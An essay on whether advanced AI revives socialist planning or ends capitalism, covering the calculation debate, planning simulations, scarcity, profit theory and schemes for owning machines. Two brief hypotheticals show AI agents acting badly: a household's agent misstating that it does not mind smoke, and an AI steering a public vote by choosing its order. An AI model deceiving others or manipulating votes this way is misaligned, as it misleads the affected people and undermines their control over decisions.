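The solution is 18 units of grain and 18 units of fuel. Farms use 3.6 units of the grain and distilleries use 5.4, which leaves 9 for consumers. Farms use 1.8 units of the fuel and distilleries use 7.2, which also leaves 9.

The calculation assumes the recipes are correct, and a mistake in one of them affects the whole plan. If fuel needs 0.4 units of grain, farms have to grow about 20.5 units instead of 18, and distilleries have to make more fuel too. The calculation also assumes that people want 9 units of each good. It leaves out production time, such as the months grain needs to grow, and allows only one way to make each good.

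Suppose engineers find another way to make a unit of fuel, using 0.1 units of grain and 0.5 units of fuel. Farms would have to grow only 13.8 units of grain, but distilleries would have to make 20.8 units of fuel. Choosing between the two methods, which is the problem Mises raised, depends on whether farmland or distilleries are scarcer, and the table doesn't show that.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method, which became part of linear programming, for finding the most valuable plan that the available resources allow. It also gives each scarce resource a shadow price, the amount by which one more unit would raise the value of the plan. Suppose the shadow prices are 10 for a hectare of land and 20 for a still used to make fuel. If a new production method would save land worth about 42 but need extra stills worth about 55, the planner should reject it.

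Mises was therefore wrong if he meant that only exchange can give capital goods numerical values. But a planner can compute shadow prices only after someone has listed the possible production methods, measured the resources and decided how much grain and fuel are worth to consumers.

### Computing the plan and collecting the facts

In his foreword to Mises's essay, Maltsev recalls the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that computers would take 30,000 years to produce a complete and consistent plan for the next year. Computing power is no longer a serious obstacle to plans like the one for grain and fuel. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) found it trivial to plan for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) solved a system of 2,600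 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second.

Other planning problems are much harder. If a ministry has 60 possible projects and can afford only some of them, there are more than a billion billion combinations. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational foundations of the human world* that an ideal allocation is irrelevant if finding it would take an astronomical amount of computing or communication. This is a good reason to distrust promises of a perfect plan. But markets don't find the perfect allocation either, and a planner who reliably came close to it would do well enough.

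Hamilton and colleagues also distinguish where information is held from where it is processed. In an election, millions of voters know their own preferences, but one commission counts the votes. An auctioneer doesn't need to know in advance what a painting is worth to each bidder. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders have no reason to misstate what it is worth to them. Central computing can therefore work with scattered knowledge, provided that people can report what they know and have reason to do so honestly.

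Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's government began in Chile in the early 1970s, was mainly an attempt to improve reporting. Factories sent in production figures almost in real time, statistical software flagged unusual changes, and only some problems went up to higher officials. Samothrakis proposes a more detailed system, in which citizens would report every day what they expected to need, and factories would report how much of each input they would use at different levels of output. A cheese factory's manager, for example, would report how much milk it takes to make one pound of cheese, then two, then three. The planner would recalculate every night. Samothrakis assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating, but Soviet managers clearly did not.

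Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), wanted planners to work in physical units and to count costs in hours of labour, including the labour that went into inputs. A unit of grain that takes 1.2 hours of direct work, for example, might take 2 hours in total. Mises had objected to this kind of accounting long before, arguing that an hour of one person's work is not equivalent to an hour of another's and that labour time leaves out the scarcity of raw materials. Advanced AI would make the objection decisive, because if machines did nearly all the work, nearly everything would have a labour cost of zero, however much land or electricity it used. Planners would have to count land, energy and machine time instead, and would again need prices of some kind to compare them.

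### When headquarters can learn what managers know

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's argument into a model of who should own what. One of its examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, and headquarters can put effort into the chain as a whole. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so everyone's reward depends on later bargaining. Owning a café strengthens a party's position in that bargaining, so who owns the cafés affects how hard each party tries.

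Suppose a little more effort by a manager adds value *V* when the manager and headquarters have one café between them. If they have both cafés, the same effort adds λ × *V*, where λ is the gain from coordination. If the manager works alone, it adds α × *V*, where α measures local autonomy. A café that depends on a shared brand and shared deliveries has a high λ and a low α.

The model divides the earnings by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for the extra effort is

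if headquarters owns both cafés: λV/6

if each manager owns a café: V/6 + αV/2

Central ownership gives the manager the greater reward when the coordination gain, λ, exceeds 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 if α is 0.2 and 2.5 if α is 0.5. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to try hard when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall above this threshold. It can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters enough.

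The model represents Hayek's argument by assuming that a manager has knowledge he or she cannot hand over. Suppose headquarters owns both cafés and one manager leaves. Nobody else knows how to run that manager's café, so headquarters and the other manager gain nothing from having it. Central ownership therefore doesn't increase anyone's effort, and local ownership is better however large λ is. If AI can learn what the manager knows from sales records, cameras and conversations, headquarters can run the café without the manager, and the threshold applies again.

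Headquarters must also be able to handle all this information. If it can process only *K* of *N* cafés, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can process half of them needs a λ of about 2.4. If AI lets it process all 100, a λ of about 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and give away samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest retail firms had less than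 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent now. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017.

This evidence fits the predictions, but most of it predates modern AI, and cheap imports or weak competition policy could also have helped large chains. It is also evidence of planning growing within capitalism rather than replacing it. Walmart buys from suppliers, competes for customers and borrows at market prices, so it doesn't have to solve Mises's problem.

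The model also becomes less informative once machines replace the managers. In the model, ownership affects total output only by changing how much effort people make. If AI systems ran every café as well as possible regardless of who owned it, the model would provide no reason to prefer either kind of ownership. Coordination would still be valuable, but separate owners might achieve it by contract.

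Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could move in the other direction, from headquarters to local owners. Franchise chains often have a manual for local decisions, while the tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. If AI made a restaurant owner as good as headquarters at forecasting demand and managing stock, the owner might not need the chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as ChatGPT did in reaching 100 million users within two months, and cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. In a footnote he doubts that a model of firms can support broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism. By the same logic, he writes, AI might bring about "a new era of entrepreneurial democratic capitalism".

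Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge may move outwards from the centre, but think the need for coordination would still favour central decision-making where businesses depend heavily on each other. That is plausible for an electricity grid but much less so for restaurants. Goldfarb's argument depends on small firms being able to get good AI at a reasonable price, which would be less likely if a few companies kept the best systems to themselves.

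### A simulated planner and a simulated market

In June 2026 Fernández Salguero published a computer simulation in which a planner outperformed a market. Each simulated world has 150 sectors and is run under both the planner and the market. Performance is measured by a loss score that combines 11 kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution. Over ten worlds the planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31. A version of the market with more hedging and smoother prices scored 0.27. The planner also won in each of 100 further worlds.

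Fernández Salguero explains that the simulation's design favoured the planner. The simulation assigned 140 firms to 150 sectors at random. In one typical simulated world, this left 61 sectors with no firm, and no new firm could enter, however high the price rose. The planner set an output for every sector and was given the true production recipes, capacities and quality requirements. Its estimates of demand were off by only about 3 per cent on average.

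The scoring helped the planner too. The program set the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the planner did. The planner also followed a rule that protected essential goods, which counted heavily in the score, while the market had no public reserves or rationing. The score compared the planner's total output with what consumers wanted, without subtracting what production used up. In the economy of grain and fuel, this would credit the planner with 18 units of grain for consumers, even though farms and distilleries use up half of it. But the market's firms did not have to buy inputs, which made production easier for them than it would be in reality.

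Fernández Salguero concludes that the simulation does not establish that planning works better in reality. It does show how much such comparisons depend on the information each side starts with. A fairer version would have to make the planner collect its data from firms that might lie, and let firms enter, fail and invent things. The simulation treats innovation only as one of the losses, so it does not count new products as a benefit of the market.

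### Choices that create knowledge

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, accept that AI could combine information without a market, but doubt that it could get that information from people. Someone may not be able to say how much a quieter flat is worth to them until they see two flats at different rents. The market makes them choose, and their choice reveals the answer. Goldstein and Salib also mention a stronger view from Hayek's later work, that the answer may not exist before the choice, in which case a better survey could not find it.

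This argument is strong against a planner who sends people goods without asking, but weaker against one who lets them choose in shops. Mises and Lange both assumed that people under socialism could trade or buy consumer goods, and a state that owned every machine could still offer flats at different rents and see which ones people took. AI might let the state run many more small trials than shops do now. Finding out what consumers want therefore requires choices and some kind of prices, but not private ownership of the machines.

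Samothrakis accepts that the objection about knowledge is "still very valid", but argues that most people's main needs are similar and change slowly, so software can forecast them. His plan would cover these needs and leave the rest to the market. Demand for bread or electricity is easier to forecast than which films or medicines people will want in ten years.

New products are the hardest case for a planner, because someone has to commit resources before anyone can know whether the idea is good. Markets have an advantage here because thousands of owners can each back an idea that everyone else considers foolish, and they lose their own money if it fails. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) states the stronger position of Mises's followers, that without private ownership and free enterprise people cannot create the information an economy needs. That goes too far, since universities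 and public laboratories have created a great deal of useful knowledge. A planner could imitate the market by giving many rival teams their own budgets and letting most of them fail, though the Soviet record suggests that letting them fail would be the difficult part.

Independent judgement could become rarer in markets as well. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that a few companies dominate AI development and that much of humanity might come to get its information from the same model. If a thousand investors relied on that model, they might reject the same good idea for the same reason. Acemoglu still prefers decentralisation. He also objects to planning by AI because it would concentrate the kind of power Stalin used to seize Ukraine's grain.

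Goldstein and Salib add that under ideal conditions a competitive market already reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, so even a perfect planner could not reallocate goods to everyone's benefit. But they acknowledge that a planner could still do better than a market by being cheaper to run. Real markets also often fall short of the ideal.

### How AI could widen markets

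AI could also make markets cheaper to use. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market is costly, because buyers have to find sellers, check their quality, negotiate terms and enforce the contract. A firm avoids some of these costs by giving instructions, but it becomes harder to manage as it grows. It should stop growing when organising one more task within the firm costs as much as buying it on the market.

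Suppose a bakery could save 20 pounds a day by hiring delivery vans from strangers instead of keeping its own. If finding and checking the vans costs 30 pounds a day, the bakery keeps its own. If an AI agent, a program that acts on the bakery's behalf, can find and check them for 1 pound, the bakery sells its vans and uses the market. But AI could also make the bakery's own vans cheaper to manage. If they are badly run now, the saving could exceed 20 pounds a day, and the bakery would keep them. Cheaper contracts favour smaller firms and wider markets, while cheaper management favours larger firms and more planning. Whether markets grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further, and neither Coase's theory nor the model of the café chain predicts which will.

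AI agents would need to become reliable traders before people trusted them with much of this. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop, an experiment that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention. The model failed to make a profit and made some comically bad choices. It is now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

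Lower bargaining costs could also help with harms that markets now ignore. In 1960 Coase considered what would happen if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a factory's smoke does 100 pounds of damage a day to a laundry, and a filter would cost 60 pounds a day. The filter is fitted whoever holds the legal right. The factory pays for it if the laundry has a right to clean air, and the laundry pays if the factory has a right to pollute, because in both cases the filter costs less than the damage. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to bring bargaining costs closer to zero by making it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and monitor agreements. They cite Shahidi and co-authors, who call the limit of this process the "Coasean singularity".

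Some obstacles would remain even if bargaining were free. If the smoke did 1 pound of damage to each of a thousand households, the households would gain together by paying for the filter. But each would do better if the others paid, so its AI agent might claim that the household did not mind the smoke. A government could solve this by taxing the smoke or requiring the filter if it could estimate the damage, which AI might help it do.

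A planner that used AI would have to compete with a market of AI agents. Planning would replace markets on efficiency grounds only if AI improved planning more than it improved markets, and there is no good evidence yet that it would. However, efficient bargaining would not help people with nothing to offer. In the example of the factory and the laundry, the filter is installed whichever of them has the rights, but the laundry is 60 pounds a day poorer if the factory has them.

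## Whether abundance would end prices and profit

Planning and markets are both ways to decide who gets scarce goods. If advanced AI could produce enough of everything, nobody would need to decide, and capitalism might fade away without anyone replacing it. Many Marxists expect capitalism to end for a different reason. They think production without workers would yield no profit.

### Why cheap goods can still be scarce

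Economists call a good scarce when people would want more of it than exists if it were free. If 2,000 people want the 500 free seats at a concert, the seats are scarce even if all 2,000 are millionaires. Poverty means having too little to live decently, which can happen even in a city where shops throw food away.

A fall in price does not necessarily end scarcity, because people may respond by using much more. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with a fixed amount of land and a general resource, such as energy, that people can either use directly or turn into machine-made goods. If people care equally about land and the general resource, then

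total rent on land = M − qX

Here M is the total amount of the general resource, q is the amount needed to make one good, and X is the number of goods people buy. Suppose M is 100, q is 1 and X is 40, so the rent on land is 60. Automation then cuts q to 0.1. If people buy 200 goods, production uses 20 units of the resource, and the rent rises to 80 because people have more left to spend on land. If they buy 600, production uses 60 units and the rent falls to 40. Each good costs a tenth as much as before in both cases, but in the second, production uses more of the resource than it did before automation. Song calls a good abundant only if total spending on it, qX, shrinks towards zero.

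Food in rich countries has moved in that direction. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent now, as Imas notes in *What will be scarce?*, because farms became far more productive and people can only eat so much. Computing has so far gone the other way. Each calculation costs far less than it did a decade ago, yet the five largest cloud companies invested about 380 billion dollars in 2025, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* gives an estimate of 755 billion for 2026. Some of this investment depends on future demand, which may not appear.

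### Marx's argument that automation destroys profit

In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* (2026), Milanović applies Marx's formula for the rate of profit to AI:

profit rate = s / (c + v)

The letter v stands for wages, c for machinery and materials, and s for surplus value, the value workers add beyond their wages. With a surplus of 50, wages of 50 and machinery of 100, the profit rate is 50/150, or 33 per cent. Suppose firms replace most of their workers, so that wages fall to 10, machinery rises to 190 and the surplus falls to 10. The rate is then 10/200, or 5 per cent, even though workers still add twice what they are paid. With no workers, it would be zero. Each firm still has a reason to automate, because the first to do so cuts its costs while its rivals still charge the old price.

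The result depends on the labour theory of value, in which a good's value is the labour time normally needed to make it, including the labour that went into its materials and machines. As a machine wears out, it passes its own value on to the goods it helps make, but only workers create new value. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, explicitly makes this assumption and derives from it a profit rate of zero when AI replaces nearly all labour and no new kinds of work appear.

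Marxists were already debating full automation in the 1980s. Morris-Suzuki, in *Robots and Capitalism*, discussed the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel's view that total automation was the limit of capitalism. Steedman, in a reply also called *Robots and Capitalism*, objected that a fully automated economy would have no surplus value but could still pay its private owners a positive rate of profit. If 100 robots can replace the ones that wear out and build 5 more in a year, using free sunlight and ore, their owner makes a profit of 5 per cent. A Marxist could say that the 5 new robots have no value because they contain no labour, but the owner can still use, rent out or exchange them. This refutes the claim that profit must disappear along with labour.

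Milanović does not expect AI to end profit either, because he thinks people will want more of what humans do better than machines, such as nursing, sport and excellent teaching. Suppose the automated sector has the figures above, and a second, labour-intensive sector has machinery of 20, wages of 80 and a surplus of 80. Together the two sectors earn 90 on capital of 300. Investors move their money where it earns more, until both sectors earn the average rate of 30 per cent. The automated sector then makes a profit of 60, although its workers produced a surplus of only 10.

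Milanović adds that full automation would also end profit on non-Marxist grounds, because people without wages could not buy what the machines made. A commenter on his essay replied with a result from the economist Michał Kalecki. If workers spend all their wages and there is no government or foreign trade, total profits equal what owners spend on consumption and investment. Owners who spent 60 on yachts and 40 on new machines would together earn 100 in profit, with or without workers. The economy could still slump if owners tried to save without investing, and the loss of wages might well cause a slump at first, but weak demand doesn't make profit impossible.

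### Returns when machines no longer need workers

Mainstream growth theory has its own reason for returns to fall, which does not rely on the labour theory of value. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands. As owners add machines to a fixed number of workers, each machine adds less output, so the return falls. If machines can do all the work themselves, this limit disappears. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, represent this case as

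output = A × K + B × L

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers and B the output of each worker. A is the output of each machine, or equivalently how many new machines it can build in a year. One more machine always adds A, however many there are already.

The table compares this with a standard formula in which machines need workers: output = 0.2 × √(K × L). It uses L = 100 workers and A = 0.1.

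| Machines | Yearly return if machines need workers | Yearly return if machines replace workers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 400 | 5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |

In the last column, the return stays the same while labour's share of income falls. If the workers produce 10 units by themselves, their share drops from 50 per cent with 100 machines to about 1 per cent with 10,000.

Returns can fall even if AI fully replaces workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI that substitutes perfectly for workers but still needs ordinary capital, such as buildings. Adding AI without adding buildings lowers what each unit of AI earns, just as each extra worker in a crowded workshop adds less. Returns therefore depend on whether the supply of anything machines need stays fixed as machines multiply. Land would stay fixed, although robots could put up more buildings.

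Land and natural resources could limit growth after full automation, but how much is uncertain. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income today, a share that is not noticeably rising. If it stayed at 5 per cent after full automation, the limit would be mild. In their formula, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that does not go to reproducible capital. With technical progress of 1 per cent a year, growth is 1.5 per cent when capital receives a third of income, and 20 per cent when it receives 95 per cent. But if machines could not make up for a shortage of some resource, growth would eventually stop, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned that resource.

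Even where returns fall, they would probably not reach zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that people stop adding capital when it no longer pays them enough for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year after depreciation. Rapid progress would lead them to stop sooner by making machines obsolete faster. A robot that costs 100,000 dollars and earns 20,000 a year returns only 5 per cent if a better model cuts its value by 15,000 in the same year.

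### When copies cost nothing

The journalist Paul Mason argued that information technology "dissolves the price mechanism", a claim that Left Futures criticises in *No, robots are not going to take all the jobs* (2017). Mason draws on the economist Paul Romer's work on the economics of ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea, such as a recipe, unlike a loaf of bread, which is gone once someone eats it. Competition tends to push a price down to the cost of making one more unit, which for a digital copy is close to zero. At that price, a program that cost 10 million dollars to write would earn none of it back. Patents and copyright prevent this by banning unauthorised copies, so information often has a price because the law makes it scarce.

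AI could weaken the case for those laws by making the first copy cheap as well. *The OnlyFans Economy*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*'s online edition, argues that creators need less legal encouragement when machines can produce text, images and code for almost nothing, and that proof of who made something becomes scarce instead. Research that needs long experiments would still be expensive. But Goldstein and Salib observe that the cost of a discovery per person falls as more people use it. A billion-dollar discovery would cost $10 per person if 100 million people used it and $1 if a billion did. Governments could pay for it with subsidies or prizes and let everyone copy the result.

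Mason's claim is therefore reasonable for designs, but not for the things people make from them, which still require materials. AI models are in between, because anyone with a model's file can copy it at almost no cost, but each answer takes chip time and electricity that another user could have had.

### Goods that would stay scarce

| Good | What limits it | What could ease the limit |
|---|---|---|
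| Land | Nobody can reproduce a location | Taller buildings and faster transport |
| Energy | The number of power stations and solar panels | Machines that build more of them |
| Minerals | The cost of extracting them from poor ores | Cheap energy and recycling |
| Computing power | Chips, chip factories and electricity | More efficient chips, unless demand grows as fast |
| Status | A rank is worth having because others lack it | Very little |
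| Human attention | The hours in a day | AI, where people don't mind who attends to them |

Energy and minerals are the least certain entries. Sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it, according to Trammell and Korinek, and with enough energy miners could extract rare metals from ordinary rock. That leaves room for a great deal of growth, but if energy use grew by 20 per cent a year, it would reach the limit set by sunlight in about 47 years.

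Owning chips stays lucrative only as long as users compete for them. In one simulation in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, people want a fixed amount of AI services while chips become steadily more productive, and the income from owning chips falls almost to nothing. In another, chips limit total output to less than people want, and that income rises by about a third.

No increase in production can give everyone the best view or first place. In experiments that Imas describes, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product once they learned that some randomly chosen others could not have it. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made art print but only 21 per cent to one made with AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of measurable tasks will fall towards zero, while goods that confer status or need a human to vouch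 for them will become relatively more expensive.

Imas expects spending and jobs to move towards work in which the human is part of the product, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. That would supply Milanović's second sector. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) accepts that this shift is possible but argues that it probably wouldn't keep labour's share of income high, because land, patented goods and other scarce things would compete for the same money. Human services would also compete for customers' time. Someone who prefers driverless taxis would not take one with a driver even if the ride were free, and a live concert might lose its audience to much better entertainment. The experiments with art prints show that people now value human work for its own sake, but not how much of it they would choose if the alternatives were far better than today's.

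### If private property became harder to protect

AI could also put pressure on capitalism without making anything abundant. Gomes (2026), in *Capitalism may be reinventing socialism*, argues that private property works only if it is cheap to enforce. A bank deposit belongs to its owner because the bank can tell who the owner is, but AI makes it much easier to fake a voice, a face or a document. Quantum computers may add to the cost by forcing banks to change their cryptography. Several central banks tested a payment system designed to resist such computers. It worked, but verifying signatures took about seven times as long.

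Gomes expects this to favour large, central institutions, because one weak bank can endanger the others and checking identities is cheaper on a large scale. Digital ledgers that no one controls would not remove the need for such institutions. After North Korean hackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, the ledgers recorded where the money went, but the FBI still had to ask companies to block it. Gomes's example of central control within a market economy is Singapore, where the state owns 75 to 80 per cent of the land and private firms do much of the building.

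The argument gives a good reason to expect stronger registries and more supervision of banks, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect capitalism to end. AI can also detect forgeries, and a signature that takes seven times as long to check may still take a fraction of a second. A powerful registry could protect private shares without changing who owns them. The system would change only if the institutions that verified ownership took ownership of most productive assets themselves, as Singapore's state did with land.

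### Which goods could leave the market

Some writers respond to falling prices by looking for another measure of value. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines something's value as its contribution to people's lasting ability to flourish, within social and environmental limits, compared with what would have happened without it. An AI tutor that taught a million children to read would have great value even if it were free. Unlike Marx's theory, Ruan's sets out what societies ought to aim for and does not try to explain prices, which Ruan keeps as a partial signal of what is still scarce. The theory would be useful for judging an economy, but Ruan deliberately offers no formula, so a planner could not use it to decide whether a particular hectare should hold a school or a solar farm.

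Goldstein and Salib doubt that a "post-scarcity" society, in which nobody has to give up one good to get another, will ever exist. People's satisfaction might approach a maximum without reaching it, so they would always want a little more of something. Population could also grow with production. If output rose 100-fold and the population 50-fold, output per person would only double.

Some trade-offs would remain, but they can be too small to justify charging a price. Water is scarce in the strict sense, yet parks provide drinking fountains free because charging for each sip would cost more than the water. Basic food, clothing or medical advice could also become free if production became cheap enough and people's demand levelled off. Information could become free more easily because copies never run out, though someone would still have to pay for the first one.

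Companies could still profit even if goods were free to consumers. A government could buy bread from privately owned robot bakeries and give it away, much as governments now pay private builders for roads that anyone can use. Bread would have no price in the shops, but the bakeries would still compete for contracts and pay dividends.

Even if other goods became abundant, a society would still have to decide who gets land, status goods and any computing power that users compete for. It could do this without a market, through queues, lotteries or equal allowances. For example, giving everyone the same number of points to spend on visits to a public beach would guarantee access, but people who dislike beaches could not swap their points for something they wanted more. A market would let them trade, though it would also give the rich more visits. If land stayed in the market, a person could have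 free food, medicine and software and still be unable to afford a place to live.

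## Who would own the machines

Owning an asset usually means having three rights: to receive its income, to control its use and to sell it. The law can separate them. Members of a pension fund receive income from its shares, but the fund's managers vote the shares and decide when to sell them. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has about 60 per cent of the votes. If machines did nearly all the work, a country could decide separately who receives their income, who controls them, and whether people may sell their claims on them.

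### How much control each scheme would give

Trammell and Ho compare proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control each would give citizens over capital. Universal basic income would give citizens the least, because they would influence the machines only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate the machines' owners. Universal basic services, such as free food and housing, would change what people received but give them no more control.

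With a sovereign wealth fund, the state is a shareholder as well as a regulator. It can vote at company meetings, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad to avoid tax. Universal basic capital would give shares to citizens, so the dividends and votes would go directly to them rather than through the state.

Trammell and Ho also describe a far more drastic version, in which each citizen owns some machines and has a device that can redirect them, shut them down or destroy them. Like strikers today, citizens could stop production by acting together, but one person acting alone would have little leverage. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risk of building kill switches into critical infrastructure, and use the idea mainly to illustrate what direct control would mean.

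The ranking is not strict. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic state fund that voted its shares aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of scattered shareholdings. Someone who owns a millionth of a company has little reason to read its accounts.

A government could also pay people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not: people might save too little, concentrated ownership might give the rich too much political power, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than individuals.

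If people can sell their shares, equal ownership may not last. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could exchange for shares in state firms or sell. Many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply. When the United States settled the land claims of Alaska Natives in 1971, it transferred 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations and gave about 80,000 people shares that they could not sell for 20 years. Congress later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. The ban kept ownership in the community, but it also prevented shareholders from selling their shares to pay for a house or an operation.

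### Market socialism and planning by vote

Limits on selling shares are central to the economist John Roemer's proposal in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Every citizen would receive the same number of coupons on reaching adulthood and could use them only to buy shares in companies. The shares would pay dividends in money. Owners could exchange their shares for other shares but not for cash, and the shares would return to the state when the owners died. These rules would prevent rich people from buying poor people's shares and prevent anyone from inheriting a fortune in shares. Companies would still compete for customers and hire workers at market wages.

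Roemer's plan is a form of market socialism, which combines social ownership with markets. Its main weakness is supervision, because no shareholder would own enough of a company to watch its managers closely. Roemer gave much of this job to banks. But public banks might keep lending to failing companies to avoid closing them, as Soviet ministries did. AI could make bad management easier to detect, but the banks would still have to act on it.

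The plan would matter much more after advanced AI. Workers now receive most of America's national income, so even dividing the rest equally would leave large differences in pay. If nearly all income went to owners, equal shares would produce nearly equal incomes.

O'Neill and colleagues would go further and replace prices for much of the economy. They suggest AI could work out what people need and the least wasteful ways to provide it, mainly through universal public services. AI tools would offer a range of plans, which citizens would discuss and choose between by direct vote. They prefer such tools to AI agents that make decisions for people. They also want AI companies to become collectively owned non-profits.

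Voting on plans would give citizens less control than it seems to if someone else chose the options or their order. Suppose three equal groups are choosing between homes, hospitals and solar farms:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Homes | Hospitals | Solar farms |
| B | Hospitals | Solar farms | Homes |
| C | Solar farms | Homes | Hospitals |

Two groups prefer homes to hospitals, two prefer hospitals to solar farms, and two prefer solar farms to homes. If the first vote is between hospitals and solar farms, hospitals win and then lose to homes. If the first vote is between homes and hospitals, homes win and then lose to solar farms. An AI system that chose the order of the votes could therefore decide the result without breaking any rule. O'Neill and colleagues also assume that the obstacle to planning is mostly computation, which is the easiest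 part of the calculation problem.

Advanced AI would end most wage labour under any of these schemes, so a scheme would itself change the economic system only if it changed ownership or coordination.

| Scheme | Who receives the income | Who controls the assets | What citizens could sell | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Owners, who pay tax to fund it | Private owners | Nothing | Redistributes within it |
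| Basic services | Owners, who pay tax to fund them | Mostly private owners | Nothing | Redistributes, unless the state produces most goods itself |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, which may pay citizens | The state, in proportion to its shares | Nothing | Changes it if the fund owns most productive assets |
| Universal basic capital | Every citizen | Every citizen | Their shares, if the rules allow | Spreads private ownership within it |
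| Roemer's market socialism | Every citizen, for life | Managers, under banks' supervision | Shares, but only for other shares | Changes ownership |
| Planning by vote | Everyone, mostly as services | Voters, and whoever sets the agenda | Nothing | Changes ownership and coordination |

### Funds in Alaska and Norway

Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2023 every resident, including children, received $1,312, according to Fortune (2024). *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. This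 may be because some people worked less while the spending created jobs for others.

This is good evidence that a small payment to everyone does not make people stop working. It is little evidence of what a payment large enough to live on would do, and that question would matter much less in an economy that did not need people's work. Alaska may be more relevant as an example of who controls such a payment. In 2016 the governor vetoed part of the money for the dividend, cutting it to about half of what the usual formula would have paid. The state supreme court upheld the cut the next year because legislators have to approve the payment annually. Alaskans receive income from the fund but have no shares in it that they could sell or vote.

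Norway's fund is much larger, at $2.1 trillion according to The Fulcrum, and now contributes more to the government's budget than oil profits do. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, or $63 billion, which is about $11,000 per person. It spends the money on public services instead of sending it to citizens, so Trammell and Ho consider the arrangement closer to universal basic services.

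Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares but controls very little. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay plan for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but the plan passed with more than 75 per cent of the vote. Small stakes also make the fund's job easier, because other investors set share prices and put pressure on managers. A fund that owned most of an economy could not rely on other investors and would have to judge for itself which companies deserved more money.

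Replacing wages would take a very large fund. To pay Americans the 60 per cent of national income that workers now receive, a fund earning 5 per cent a year would need assets worth 12 years of that income. Norway's fund, built from decades of oil revenue, is worth about four years of the country's output. Advanced AI might raise the value of assets enormously, in which case a fund that bought shares early would need to save much less.

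### Equal sharing in the kibbutzim

Members of the kibbutzim, Israeli communities that began in 1910, owned their farms, factories and houses together and received equal incomes, whether they worked as managers or cooks. By the 1980s there were about 270 kibbutzim with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily during years of high inflation. When the government brought inflation down in 1985, real interest rates rose and many could not repay their debts. Living standards fell and members left. In the late 1990s kibbutzim began to link members' incomes to their pay, and by about 2010 roughly seven in ten had done so.

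In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), the economist Ran Abramitzky found that kibbutz members with more valuable skills were more likely to leave, and that a kibbutz's wealth made its members less likely to leave. Members had to give up their part of the common property if they left, which helped keep them there. He also found that richer and more ideologically committed kibbutzim kept more of their equal sharing.

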